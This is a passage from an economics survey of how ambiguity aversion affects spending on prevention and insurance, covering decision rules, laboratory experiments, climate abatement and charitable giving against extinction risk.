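| Alarm achieves 40% or 100% of its promise | 10.3 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| The same, or 25% | 10.2 | 8.7 | 0 |

The highest multiplier possible here is 2.5, because the average baseline is 40% and a multiplier of 2.5 makes a burglary certain if she spends nothing. It takes worst-case spending to 23.0. Spending is zero in the last row because of how much the alarm's effectiveness changes its value. If the alarm works as promised, the first dollar spent on it saves four dollars of expected loss. If it achieves a quarter of its promise or less, the first dollar saves at most one dollar and every later dollar saves less, so she buys nothing.

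The worst-case rule can recommend very high spending or none to the same person, depending on which remote possibility she allows for. The smooth model's recommended spending changes by 0.2 or less.

For insurance, widening the set of scenarios has a more predictable effect. In the numerical example in *Optimal Insurance under Maxmin Expected Utility* (2020), a buyer considers every loss distribution within a given distance of a reference distribution. As that distance grows, she is willing to pay more for the best policy. She is uncertain about the loss but not about whether the policy pays, so the example has no counterpart to the feeble alarm.

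Some kinds of extra ambiguity do not change a worst-case agent's choice. The two situations that Bleichrodt and colleagues compare for the value of a statistical life have the same worst scenario, so a worst-case agent would pay the same for safety in both. Under the smooth model, the situation in which a person would pay more depends on ambiguity prudence as well as ambiguity aversion.

### When effort changes which scenario is worst

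In the examples so far, the same scenario is worst at every level of effort. But effort can help so much in the worst scenario that a different one becomes the worst.

Suppose the risk-neutral homeowner fears that either casual thieves are common, making her chance of a burglary 50%·exp(−e/5), or a few professionals are at work, making it 20% whatever she spends. The casual thieves are the worse scenario until e reaches about 4.6, where the two probabilities are equal, and each unit she spends on deterring them is worth far more than it costs. Beyond that point the professionals are the worse scenario, and spending more on the alarm wastes money because it doesn't deter them. Under the worst-case rule, she therefore spends about 4.6.

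At this point she behaves like an ambiguity-neutral person who gives the casual thieves a plausibility of one quarter. Whether she spends more or less than the benchmark depends on the plausibility the benchmark agent gives them. If it is one half, the benchmark is 8.0 and the worst-case rule lowers spending to 4.6. If it is one fifth, the benchmark is 3.5 and the rule raises spending to 4.6. In each case the smooth model moves spending in the same direction as the worst-case rule, but not as far.

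The homeowner also responds to price differently under the two rules. If a subsidy halved the cost of protection, the worst-case homeowner would buy the same amount as before, and she would not cut back until the price had quadrupled. Her value function has a kink where the two scenarios tie, and a moderate change in price doesn't move the optimum away from it. A homeowner who follows the smooth model buys more as soon as the price falls. Klibanoff and colleagues count the lack of such kinks as an advantage of their model because it makes choices easier to analyse. For a regulator deciding whether to subsidise alarms, this difference in price response could matter more than whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers spending on protection.

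### Mixing the worst case with the best

Planning only for the worst case is extreme, and many economists prefer a rule called α-maxmin, which they have applied to insurance, to portfolios and even to the risk of human extinction. It evaluates an act f by

V(f) = a·min over θ of U(f,θ) + (1 − a)·max over θ of U(f,θ)

The rule is named after the weight it puts on the worst case, written here as a because α already stands for ambiguity aversion in the smooth model. When a = 1, the rule is the worst-case rule.

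In the scaled and doubtful cases, the homeowner acts as though θ were the same weighted mix of its worst and best values. With a = 3/4, she spends 16.1 if the baseline multiplier is 0.5 or 1.5, and 20.8 if it may also be 2.5. If she doubts the alarm, she spends 7.9 when its effectiveness may be as low as 40%, and 5.6 when it may be as low as 25%. Adding a scenario still changes her spending a lot, but she now buys an alarm even if it may be weak.

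With the original pairs of scenarios, which are symmetric around their averages, ambiguity has no effect at a = 1/2 and the opposite effect below it. If the baseline range extends to 2.5, the agent spends more than the benchmark even when a is only slightly above one quarter. An agent who leans towards optimism can therefore look cautious because her range is asymmetric.

According to *Ambiguity Increases and Insurance Deductibles*, an advantage of α-maxmin is that it separates the description of the ambiguity from the person's attitude to it. The formula does separate them, but a single choice may not reveal whether a person faces more ambiguity or is more averse to it. A homeowner with a = 1/2 and multipliers from 0.5 to 2.5 spends 17.9, the same as one with a = 1 and multipliers from 0.5 to 1.5.

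The same paper finds that widening the set leaves a fully ambiguity-averse buyer's deductible unchanged if it does not change the chance of a loss above her deductible or the distribution of losses below it. Unlike a burglar alarm, the policy pays for everything above the deductible, so doubt about how large those losses might be does not matter to her.

The weight a may also vary from one decision to another. Chandrasekher, Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2022) model a person's belief as the outcome of a game between two forces, Pessimism and Optimism. In their model, the same person can avoid ambiguity in some choices and seek it in others, so an estimate of a from one precaution may not apply to another.

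### Distorting a known probability

A related family of rules starts from a single probability and exaggerates it. In the dual theory that Menahem Yaari proposed in 1987, a person values money linearly but weights probabilities. Actuaries use the same idea in distortion risk measures, which Li, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Self-protection and insurance demand with convex premium principles*, apply to prevention. With one possible loss L, the person minimises

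e + L·g(p(e))

where g rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1 and is concave if she is risk-averse. One common choice, tail value-at-risk, is the average of the worst 1 − β share of outcomes, and its distortion is g(p) = min{1, p/(1 − β)}. At β = 60%, it multiplies the loss probability by 2.5, up to a cap of 1. With a known baseline of 40%, the homeowner then spends 23.0, the same as the worst-case agent who feared a multiplier of 2.5.

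Higher risk aversion does not always mean more prevention under this theory either. A risk-neutral person stops when another unit of effort saves one unit of expected loss. For someone who distorts probabilities, the benefit at that point is g′(p) times as large and the cost is the same, so she spends more if g′(p) is above 1 and less if it is below. A concave g is steep at low probabilities and flat at high ones. Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas, whose work Peter describes as the first on prevention outside expected utility, showed more generally that greater risk aversion raises self-protection if the loss probability is below a threshold and lowers it if the probability is above.

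If g(p) = √p, for instance, the threshold relative to a risk-neutral person is 25%. Suppose a precaution costs 9 and lowers the chance of losing 100 by ten percentage points. A risk-neutral person always buys it, since it cuts the expected loss by 10. The person with the square-root distortion would pay up to 16.4 to go from 15% to 5%, but only 6.7 to go from 60% to 50%, so she buys only in the first case. Unlike the thresholds under expected utility, this one does not depend on her wealth or the size of the loss.

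The threshold also applies to ambiguity, because g(p) can stand for the highest probability that a risk-neutral worst-case agent entertains when her best estimate is p. In the scaled case, where her upper limit is always 1.5 times the estimate, the slope is 1.5 and she spends more than the benchmark. In the shifted case, where the limit is always five percentage points above the estimate, the slope is 1 and ambiguity has no effect. Peter and Toquebeuf (2025), in *Mean-preserving capacities*, build a family of rules from intervals centred on the subjective probability, which avoids the lopsided ranges that can make an optimist look cautious. If the width of such an interval is proportional to p(1 − p), so that it is zero when the loss is impossible or certain, the worst-case agent spends more than the benchmark when the loss probability at the benchmark is below one half, and less when it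 is above.

Robert and Therond (2014), in *Distortion risk measures, ambiguity aversion and optimal effort*, combine the two approaches by distorting the probabilities within each scenario and applying the smooth model across scenarios. They ask whether a more ambiguity-averse person exerts more effort to move from her initial risk to a better one. With a single possible loss, the covariance rule still applies, with g(p) in place of p. If effort cuts every possible probability by the same proportion, it is still worth most on the dangerous street as long as g does not flatten too quickly. This condition holds for the square root but can fail for tail value-at-risk. There, g(p) equals 1 for any p above 1 − β, as if the loss were certain, so slightly lowering such a probability is worth nothing.

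Robert and Therond also show that information that resolves the ambiguity is more valuable when the ambiguity is greater and when the person is more averse to it. An ambiguity-averse homeowner might therefore pay for a survey of local burglaries before deciding whether to buy an alarm.

Limited liability can remove the threshold. Konrad and Skaperdas (1993), in *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection*, find that it eliminates some of the puzzling indeterminacy about self-protection and can reverse seemingly robust results about self-insurance. Expected utility is enough to explain the effect on self-protection. If a fire would bankrupt a firm whether or not it had bought sprinklers, the owner loses nothing extra in a fire by having bought them, so a more risk-averse owner always spends more. A more ambiguity-averse owner also spends more if sprinklers cut the risk by the same number of percentage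 points in every scenario, because she thinks it more likely that the money would be lost anyway.

### Who decides which scenarios count

Critics of the worst-case rule can point to the homeowner who spends either 23.0 or nothing, depending on which scenarios are chosen. In such cases, calling the rule cautious does little to predict what it will recommend. We also cannot infer her attitude to ambiguity from the set of scenarios. *Optimal Insurance under Maxmin Expected Utility* describes a buyer with a wider set as more ambiguity-averse, but that buyer may simply know less.

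A defender of the worst-case rule can reply that evidence should determine which scenarios the homeowner considers. If trials rule out an effectiveness below 40%, she has no reason to include 25%, and her spending cannot fall to zero. But someone still has to decide how strong the evidence must be to rule out a scenario, and near 25% that decision determines whether she buys an alarm at all.

The better reply is that the smooth model also depends on numbers nobody can check, namely the plausibility of each scenario. A person who does not know the odds of a burglary may have no basis for choosing between a 1% and a 10% plausibility for the most dangerous street. In the example, moving from 1% to 10% raises her spending from 15.1 to 16.6. That is a smaller increase than the one from 17.9 to 23.0 under the worst-case rule, but the difference is reassuring only if the chosen plausibility is roughly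 right.

Defenders of the smooth model answer that it at least separates information from attitude toward ambiguity, so an economist could measure φ in one setting and use it in another. Epstein (2010) disputes this in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, using Ellsberg-style thought experiments to argue that the model's axioms do not support the separation, and that it is unclear how the model's predictions differ from those of rules based on sets of probabilities. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that their model handles the experiments naturally, and that the examples even show some of its strengths over the worst-case rule.

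The covariance rule is a mathematical result, so it holds whether or not Epstein is right. But if he is right, economists cannot justifiably interpret a more concave φ as a change in attitude alone, as they do when interpreting Snow's theorem and the opposing propositions of Alary and colleagues.

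## What experiments and observed choices show

The theorems assume that people dislike ambiguity and respond to it according to a decision rule. Experimenters have tested this assumption mostly with purchases for which the opposing theories make the same prediction. The theories disagree about precautions that reduce a risk without eliminating it. Few experiments have tested these, and their results conflict.

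### Bidding to remove a risk

In May 1994, Di Mauro and Maffioletti had 82 students at the University of York bid for protection in an auction (*An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Ambiguity*, 1996). Before each bid, every student received £10 and faced some chance of losing it all. A price on the screen climbed from zero to £10, and students pressed a key when it reached the most they would pay. The last student to drop out bought the protection at the price where the second-last had dropped out.

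Each student bid on eight situations. In four of them she knew the chance of loss, which was 3%, 20%, 50% or 80%. The other four had the same average chances, but the probability was ambiguous. At the end, a random draw picked one situation for the group to play for money.

In half of the sessions, participants could buy self-protection, which cut the chance of loss to zero. In the other half, they could buy self-insurance, which cut the loss itself to zero. Either purchase left the buyer with £10 minus the price, so only the wording could lead participants to value them differently, and it mostly did not.

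Di Mauro and Maffioletti gave each student one of three descriptions of the ambiguity. Some read an expert's best estimate, with a warning that the expert was not certain. Others read a range, such as 5% to 35%. The rest read four estimates, such as 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%, without knowing how reliable each was. The table gives the average ratio of a student's bid under ambiguity to her bid at the known probability, for self-protection only. The last row is the ratio for a risk-neutral bidder who follows the worst-case rule and so bids as if the highest probability in the range were the true one.

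| Description of the ambiguity | 3% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain best estimate | 1.62 | 1.47 | 1.20 | 2.25 |
| Range | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.01 | 1.35 |
| Four estimates | 1.11 | 1.93 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Worst-case bidder | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

All twelve observed ratios of bids under ambiguity to bids at a known probability are above 1, but Di Mauro and Maffioletti judge the effect of ambiguity to be weak. Only 32 students bid for self-protection under ambiguity, in groups of 8, 12 and 12, and a few people with very low bids at the known probability can push up an average of ratios. When the best estimate of the probability was 3%, the mean bid was 116 pence, compared with 61 pence when the probability was known to be 3%. The median bid was slightly lower under ambiguity, at 46 pence compared with 51.

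Their statistical test found a significant difference between ambiguous and known bids in 4 of the 12 self-protection conditions, all at 20% or 80%. (The note under their table of test results states the reverse, that asterisks mark bids from the same distribution. But the asterisks accompany low values of the statistic, which indicate a difference, and the text says that most conditions showed none.)

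Individual students varied a great deal. Across both markets, 17 students, most of them economics students, bid as expected utility implies. Nine paid more under ambiguity at every probability, and only two came close to the worst-case rule. The largest group, 27 students, paid more under ambiguity when the loss was unlikely and less when it was likely. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth had predicted this pattern in 1985.

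The design cannot settle the dispute over prevention, because the students paid to eliminate the risk completely, and both sides expect ambiguity aversion to raise spending in that case. A ratio above 1 suggests that some students disliked ambiguity, but it does not show what they would have paid for an alarm that might fail. The stakes were also too small to produce the cost effect. Losing £10 hardly changes the value of the next pound, so a student has no reason to regret the price of protection more after a loss.

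Related experiments share these limits. *The Valuation of Insurance under Uncertainty* (Di Mauro and Maffioletti, 2001) again found that ambiguity had only a weak effect on bids for insurance. The effect was no weaker when participants knew exactly how the experimenters would draw the unknown probability, which supports models in which people dislike a spread of probabilities even when they know how likely each one is. Hogarth and Kunreuther had found larger effects, but they paid participants a flat fee, so careless answers did not reduce participants' earnings.

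Ambiguity about the size of the loss has a weak effect too. According to *Impact Of Outcome Ambiguity On Self‐Insurance And Self‐Protection*, participants were ambiguity-averse when the possible losses were small and neutral when they were large, whatever the probability of loss.

Ambiguity had a clearer effect when the stakes were higher and the probabilities much smaller. In the insurance experiment in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012), many participants would pay nothing, whether or not they knew the probability, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay, and the rest offered more. How much participants worried explained their offers much better than their estimates of the probability did.

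### Precautions that only reduce the risk

To test the disputed cases, an experiment has to sell participants a precaution that leaves some risk. *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* (Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter, 2016) reports such an experiment with 160 students in Strasbourg. Each student made decisions for a firm that earned 80 units (8 euros) a round and might cause an accident costing a victim 90 units. The student could spend 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 units on prevention. One group knew the chance of an accident at each level of spending. Another knew only that the chance depended on which of five urns the computer drew.

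| Spending on prevention | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known chance of an accident | 87% | 59% | 38% | 22% | 9% |
| Chances across the five urns | 77–97% | 52–66% | 33–44% | 18–26% | 6–13% |

Prevention lowers the risk by more percentage points in the worst urn than in the best one, so spending narrows the ambiguity. If the firm must pay the full damage, a risk-neutral student who uses the average probabilities does best by spending 20, while one who assumes the worst urn does slightly better by spending 40. Students spent 23.40 on average when they knew the probabilities and 28.85 when they did not, a difference in the direction theory predicts.

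The result did not hold under limited liability, where the firm pays only what it has left. Average spending fell from 33.00 with known probabilities to 28.50 under ambiguity. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 2.3% in one test and 8.2% in another. The same payoff calculation does not explain the fall, since a risk-neutral student does best by spending 40 whether she uses the average or assumes the worst urn.

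Motives other than caution may have affected spending. Students did not learn until the end whether they would be paid as the firm or as the victim. Under limited liability, money spent on prevention leaves less to compensate the victim if the accident happens. Lampach and colleagues found strong effects of fairness and risk preferences on spending, but no effect of optimism, which had an important role in their theory.

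Bajtelsmit, Coats and Thistle (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices*, found the opposite of the Strasbourg result for full liability. When participants could not buy insurance, they invested more in precaution if they knew the probability of loss than if it was ambiguous. When insurance was available, they were more likely to buy it after an ambiguous increase in the probability of loss. Bajtelsmit and colleagues suggest that ambiguity may explain why people insure heavily against liability instead of taking enough care to avoid it.

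Both results are consistent with theory if spending reduced ambiguity in one experiment and increased it in the other. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot show whether spending's effect on ambiguity caused the different results.

Theory makes a definite prediction about self-insurance, but Pannequin and Ropaul's experiment in *Self-Insurance And Liability Insurance Under Ambiguity* gave it only limited support. Participants could spend money to reduce the harm from an accident. Under a negligence rule, which frees anyone who meets a legal standard of care from paying damages, most spent the socially optimal amount, and ambiguity made no difference. Under strict liability, where the injurer always pays, their behaviour under ambiguity was erratic and varied with their attitudes to ambiguity and whether insurance was available.

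A clear standard may matter more than attitudes to ambiguity, because someone who meets it no longer bears the loss and so does not have to guess how likely the accident is.

### Unknown danger and unknown reliability

An experiment at Erasmus University Rotterdam comes closest to testing whether the effect of ambiguity aversion on prevention depends on which quantity is uncertain. Its 117 participants chose whether to insure against losses when the insurer might not pay. In one task, they faced a 10% chance of losing €17.50 and could buy a policy for €1.40 that would fail to pay 20% of the time, leaving a 2% chance of an uncovered loss. A €1.40 alarm that failed to stop one burglar in five would likewise cut a 10% chance of loss to 2%.

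The experimenters varied whether participants knew the chance of a loss and whether they knew the chance that the policy would fail. They represented each known chance with a bag of coloured tokens and each unknown chance with a bag of lettered tokens in unknown proportions. If only the chance of a loss is unknown, Snow's theorem applies and ambiguity aversion should raise demand. If only the chance of failure is unknown, demand should fall, as Peter and Ying predicted in *Do you trust your insurer?* (2020).

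Participants bought the policy less often when they did not know how reliable it was. The data were 13 times as likely if this doubt lowered demand as if it had no effect. *Contract nonperformance risk and uncertainty in insurance markets* (Biener, Landmann and Santana-Penczynski, 2019) reports a large experiment with the same kind of contract, in which the risk of default also reduced demand by 17.1 percentage points and uncertainty about default reduced it by 14.5 points.

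The results gave less support to Snow's prediction. Across all the choices, not knowing the chance of a loss had no effect on demand, probably because these participants were not consistently ambiguity-averse. In separate tasks, most avoided ambiguity when a loss was unlikely, were neutral at 50% and sought it at higher probabilities. People who seek ambiguity give extra weight to good scenarios, which reverses the prediction, so the effects at low and high probabilities could cancel out.

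When the experimenters kept only the choices with a loss probability of 40% or less, the data were 40 times as likely under Snow's prediction as under no effect. Even then, a direct comparison of demand under unknown danger and under unknown reliability showed no difference, although theory predicts a clear one.

The evidence that ambiguity aversion explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect's direction. Participants who were more ambiguity-averse in the separate tasks did not react more strongly to an unknown chance of failure. A general measure of ambiguity aversion may be too crude to capture attitudes that change with the probability, or participants may have distrusted the policy for another reason, such as the difficulty of the calculation.

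Berger's precautionary motive requires ambiguity prudence, but the Rotterdam participants leaned slightly towards ambiguity imprudence. An earlier experiment by Aurélien Baillon, Harris Schlesinger and Gijs van de Kuilen found ambiguity prudence, but with gains instead of losses. Prevention concerns losses, so the Rotterdam result is more relevant, though it comes from only five choices per person.

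No laboratory or field study published between 2022 and 2026 seems to have held a precaution's average effect fixed while varying whether it narrows or widens the ambiguity. Testing Courbage and Peter's model of vaccination requires data that separate doubt about the disease from doubt about the vaccine, and no field study seems to vary the two independently.

### Insensitivity to changes in probability

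People may also spend little on prevention because they respond too weakly to differences in probability, an explanation that does not involve ambiguity aversion. Han Bleichrodt has called this low spending "the prevention puzzle".

The York bids show this insensitivity even for known probabilities. For self-protection, the average bid was 61 pence at a 3% chance of loss, about twice the expected loss of 30 pence. At 80%, it was 637 pence, well below the expected loss of 800 pence. The average bid rose only about tenfold while the expected loss rose almost 27-fold. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, multiplying an ambiguous probability by 1,000 had almost no effect on what people would pay.

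Someone who reacts weakly to a higher probability of a loss will also see little benefit in lowering it. Baillon and colleagues modeled prevention with a probability-weighting function that is steep near zero and one and flat in between. In the flat part, cutting the probability of a loss by ten percentage points feels like a cut of less than ten, so people spend too little on prevention.

Einhorn and Hogarth's model extends this to ambiguity. A person starts from an estimate p and adjusts it to

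S(p) = p + q·[(1 − p) − p^b]

where q is the amount of ambiguity she perceives, between 0 and 1, and b is her attitude to it. With b = 1, this simplifies to S(p) = q + (1 − 2q)·p. She overestimates probabilities below one half and underestimates those above it.

Suppose that q is 0.15 and a burglary would cost a risk-neutral homeowner 100. If she knows the probabilities, cutting the chance of a burglary from 20% to 10% is worth 10 to her. Under ambiguity she treats 20% as 29% and 10% as 22%, so the same cut is worth only 7. But eliminating a 10% risk is worth 22, because no doubt remains once the risk is gone. Ambiguity therefore makes her willing to pay more to eliminate a risk and less to reduce it, even if the reduction would be equally effective in every scenario.

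Lampach and colleagues derive a similar effect from a different decision rule. Their decision maker relies partly on the official probability and partly on her own belief. If prevention does not change her own belief, she spends less on it than she would if the probability were known, whether she is an optimist or a pessimist.

An experiment in which ambiguity lowers precaution, like that of Bajtelsmit and colleagues, cannot by itself confirm the cost effect or doubts about effectiveness, because insensitivity would also lower precaution.

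Some predictions based on insensitivity have also failed, though. With roughly linear utility, the usual weighting function implies that fairly priced but unreliable insurance should appeal most when a loss is unlikely. The Rotterdam participants bought it more often as the loss became more likely, including those whose other choices fitted that function. Baillon and colleagues did not find the predicted pattern when they tried to nudge health behaviour in a field experiment in the Philippines.

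Other laboratory experiments with known probabilities have produced mixed results. Tim Krieger and Jan Mayrhofer found in 2017 that more prudent people invest less in prevention, which is consistent with expected utility theory. Takehito Masuda and Eungik Lee found in 2019 that their participants spent too little regardless of when the loss occurred. They argued that expected utility theory could not explain this and suggested probability weighting as a possible explanation.

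### An experiment that would separate the positions

One experiment could test these explanations against each other by having every participant value several precautions with the same average effect. Suppose a participant may lose 100, and the chance of loss is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. Three of the precautions lower the average chance from 30% to 15% but divide the reduction differently between the two scenarios. A fourth starts from a known 30% chance and also lowers it to 15% on average, but its effectiveness is uncertain. A fifth removes the risk.

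The table gives the most a risk-neutral person would pay for each under four theories. The smooth model uses the exponential φ with α = 0.05, and the last column uses Einhorn and Hogarth's formula with b = 1 and q = 0.15.

| Precaution | Chance of loss afterwards | Ambiguity-neutral | Smooth model | Worst-case rule | Insensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance | 10% or 20% | 15 | 16.8 | 20 | 10.5 |
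| Removes 15 points | 5% or 25% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Removes 18 points if the chance is 20%, 12 if it is 40% | 2% or 28% | 15 | 13.4 | 12 | 10.5 |
| Uncertain effect on a known 30% | 5% or 25% | 15 | 12.6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Removes the risk | 0% | 30 | 32.4 | 40 | 36 |

The precaution that halves the chance is the most informative case, because ambiguity aversion raises its value above 15 and insensitivity lowers it. Experiments have mostly studied the cases in the last two rows, which do not distinguish the theories because both predict more money for complete elimination and less for an uncertain effect.

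Participants would also need to value the same cuts with known probabilities, because the predictions are about how ambiguity changes those values. The average chance of loss should stay well below one half, where most people are ambiguity-averse. The table leaves out the cost effect because it assumes risk neutrality. An experiment could detect that effect only if the possible loss were large compared with participants' wealth. Even then the effect may be small, as it was for the earlier alarm that removed the same number of points on either street.

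A field version could use a new strain of influenza, where both the chance of infection and the vaccine's efficacy are uncertain. Clinics could randomly send patients a leaflet giving the range of estimates for either infection or efficacy, and record who gets vaccinated. Some leaflets would need to express efficacy as the proportion of cases prevented, and others as the percentage-point reduction in the chance of infection. If people respond to a range as ambiguity aversion predicts, uncertainty about infection should encourage vaccination more when the leaflet gives efficacy as a proportion.

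## Climate policy and the prevention of catastrophes

No experiment can test what people would pay to prevent a planetary catastrophe, but climate scientists have quantified how much they disagree about one. Researchers can use those estimates to check whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers spending on prevention in a real public decision.

Climate forecasts come from many models, each built on plausible assumptions, and nobody knows which to trust. Heal and Millner (2015) object that the traditional approach merges these forecasts into a single distribution, so a planner's lack of confidence in the models cannot influence her choices. A planner who follows this approach is the ambiguity-neutral benchmark.

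### Disagreement about the Atlantic currents

Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni (2017), in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks Under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, treat cutting emissions, or abatement, as self-protection that society pays for one period before the danger. Each expert θ has a view p(a,θ) of the chance of catastrophe at abatement a. They measure disagreement by the variance of these chances across experts:

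σ²(a) = Var[ p(a,θ) ]

Abatement reduces disagreement about the probability of catastrophe, p, if the experts who think a catastrophe most likely also tend to expect abatement to lower p the most. This is because the variance of their estimates, σ², changes with abatement at a rate of twice the covariance between p and pₐ, the change in p from a little more abatement. Berger and colleagues conclude that in this case a planner with constant ambiguity aversion abates more than an ambiguity-neutral one.

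The variance has the same weakness here as in Berger's own working paper. Suppose three equally credible experts put the chance at 10%, 30% and 50%, and a little more abatement would lower it by 1, 6 and 2 points respectively. The variance falls, and the average cut is 3 points. With constant ambiguity aversion, the planner weights the pessimist t times as heavily as the middle expert, and the middle expert t times as heavily as the optimist. Her weighted average cut is above 3 points only while t is between 1 and 2. A more ambiguity-averse planner abates less than the benchmark, because she mostly listens to an expert who expects little from abatement. (In the manuscript, the proof replaces φ′(U) with U inside a covariance, a step that can fail with three or more experts.)

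Experts' actual beliefs are therefore decisive. Berger and colleagues use a study published in 2007, in which Kirsten Zickfeld and others interviewed 12 leading climate scientists about the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat towards the North Atlantic. Eleven of the scientists estimated the probability that global warming by 2100 would make the circulation collapse, defined as losing more than 90% of its strength. Three of them saw no chance at any level of warming. For 2°C of warming, four put the chance at 5% or more. For 4°C, three put it at 40% or more, and for 6°C, two put it at 90%.

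The experts disagree little about the probability of collapse if warming is limited but a great deal if it is high, so abatement narrows their disagreement. This is close to Snow's case, in which effort scales down an uncertain danger. The curves that Berger and colleagues fitted to the answers exaggerate the pattern somewhat, because they set the probability to zero for every expert if there is no further warming. That rules out an expert who thinks the collapse is already unavoidable. If the most pessimistic expert held that view, abatement would help least in the worst scenario, and strong ambiguity aversion could reduce abatement.

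Berger and colleagues also considered hypothetical experts whose curves were parallel, so abatement did not change their disagreement. Only the precautionary motive could then affect the planner, and its effect was barely visible unless her aversion was very high. In the real data, how abatement changes the experts' disagreement matters far more than the finer shape of the planner's preferences.

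### How much more abatement

To estimate the size of the effect, Berger and colleagues added the possible collapse to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. If the collapse happens, the world loses a further 20% of GDP every year after 2100. The planner has one coefficient, ρ, for risk aversion and another, µ, for aversion to disagreement between models. She is ambiguity-neutral if the two are equal and ambiguity-averse if µ is larger.

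The table shows how far the planner cuts total emissions over 2010–2100 below 3,813 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the optimal amount in DICE without a catastrophe.

| Risk aversion ρ | Ambiguity-neutral (µ = ρ) | µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 17% |
| 1 | 15% | 19% |
| 4 | 23% | 27% |
| 10 | 42% | 42% |

Ambiguity aversion raises abatement by three to four percentage points in each of the first three rows. In the last row, µ = 10 is the ambiguity-neutral value. Risk aversion and the inclusion of the catastrophe together have a larger effect. The abstract's claim that the structure of disagreement is "the key driver of optimal abatement" is true of the direction of ambiguity aversion's effect, but much less true of total abatement. With a risk-neutral planner, the social cost of carbon (the damage from one more tonne) is $17.7 without the catastrophe, $20.4 with it, and $21.1 if µ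 is also raised to 10.

The cost effect returns when a planner can save as well as abate, as she can in DICE. Her abatement still rises with µ at every level of risk aversion that Berger and colleagues tried, so the narrowing of disagreement must outweigh any cost effect here.

The size of the increase is uncertain, partly because few estimates of µ exist. It also depends on the loss, and Berger and colleagues call the 20% loss "rather speculative". At ρ = 4, raising µ from 0 to 10 increases abatement by 1.3% if the loss is 10% of GDP, 8.1% if it is 20% and 19.8% if it is 30%. These figures overstate the effect of ambiguity aversion because a planner with µ = 0 and ρ = 4 likes ambiguity.

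The direction of the effect is more secure. Berger and colleagues report similar qualitative results for the worst-case rule and for uncertainty about how much warming each tonne of emissions causes. The covariance rule would suggest the second result, because abating a tonne prevents the most warming in the scenario where a tonne does the most harm. They also prove that if experts agree on the probability of collapse but not on its cost, a planner with constant or decreasing ambiguity aversion always abates more.

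### Human extinction

There are no comparable expert curves for human extinction, and philosophers have approached the question through charitable giving. Suppose an altruist can fund either a proven project worth 1 unit or an effort to prevent extinction, and that humanity's survival is worth 100 units.

If she knows that the effort would work but not whether it is needed, the total value of the world is:

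| | Extinction is coming | Humanity is safe anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Proven project | 1 | 101 |
| Extinction effort | 100 | 100 |

If she knows that extinction is coming but not whether the effort would stop it, the values are:

| | The effort would work | The effort would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Proven project | 1 | 1 |
| Extinction effort | 100 | 0 |

In the first table the effort guarantees 100, so ambiguity aversion makes it more attractive. An ambiguity-neutral altruist prefers the project only if she puts the chance of extinction below 1%. If she finds 0.1% and 1.5% equally plausible, her average is 0.8% and she backs the project. A worst-case altruist with the same two estimates assumes 1.5% and backs the effort.

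In the second table, the project guarantees 1, and ambiguity aversion favours it. If 0.1% and 3% are equally plausible chances that the effort works, the neutral altruist backs the effort because the average is above 1%, while the worst-case altruist backs the project.

These are extreme versions of two cases from earlier sections, removing a risk of unknown size and using an alarm that may not work against a known danger. Real efforts to prevent extinction are rarely certain to work or to be needed. In any scenario, the effort beats the project by 100·s − 1, where s is the chance that the effort prevents an extinction that would otherwise happen.

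Suppose the probability of extinction without the effort is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The effort lowers that probability by s, which is 2 percentage points in one scenario and 0.2 in the other, and the alternative project is worth as much as a 1-point reduction. An ambiguity-neutral altruist prefers the effort by 0.1 points, whichever scenario has the larger s. A worst-case altruist considers only the 50% scenario. She prefers the effort by 1 point if s is 2 there, and the project by 0.8 points if s is 0.2. Those who say that ambiguity aversion counts against work on extinction must therefore hold that such work helps least where extinction is most likely.

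Both tables also assume that extinction is the worst outcome. Richard Pettigrew has argued that if we must avoid risk on behalf of future people, total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, are pushed towards favouring extinction. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, disputes that respect for future people's attitudes requires us to avoid risk in this way. Their argument is about risk, but ambiguity raises a similar problem. If survival might lead to a future worse than extinction, an ambiguity-averse altruist gives that scenario extra weight. Preventing extinction is worth least to her in that scenario, so ambiguity aversion can reduce the value she places on prevention.

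### Buchak on risk, ambiguity and giving

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, compares three programmes with the same expected value. In her example, the world may end up with a value of −100 (such as nuclear war), 0 or 100 (such as the settlement of other galaxies). A steady programme, such as handing out mosquito nets, adds 1 to expected value for certain. "Existential insurance" cuts the probability of the bad outcome by one percentage point, and an "existential lottery ticket" raises the probability of the good one by the same amount.

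Someone who avoids risk, in Buchak's sense of giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability, ranks the insurance first and the lottery ticket last. Ambiguity aversion changes the order. Buchak supposes that the effect of either existential programme could be anything from 0.01 − s to 0.01 + s, and applies α-maxmin. Write a again for the weight on the worst case. Each existential programme is then worth

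1 − (2a − 1)·100s

With s = 0.01 and a = 3/4, that is 0.5, half the value of the steady programme. Buchak notes that the steady programme can beat both of the others only for someone who is ambiguity-averse. If the three are equally good on average, dislike of risk is the wrong reason to prefer mosquito nets. For someone who dislikes both risk and ambiguity, the choice between nets and insurance depends on which dislike is stronger.

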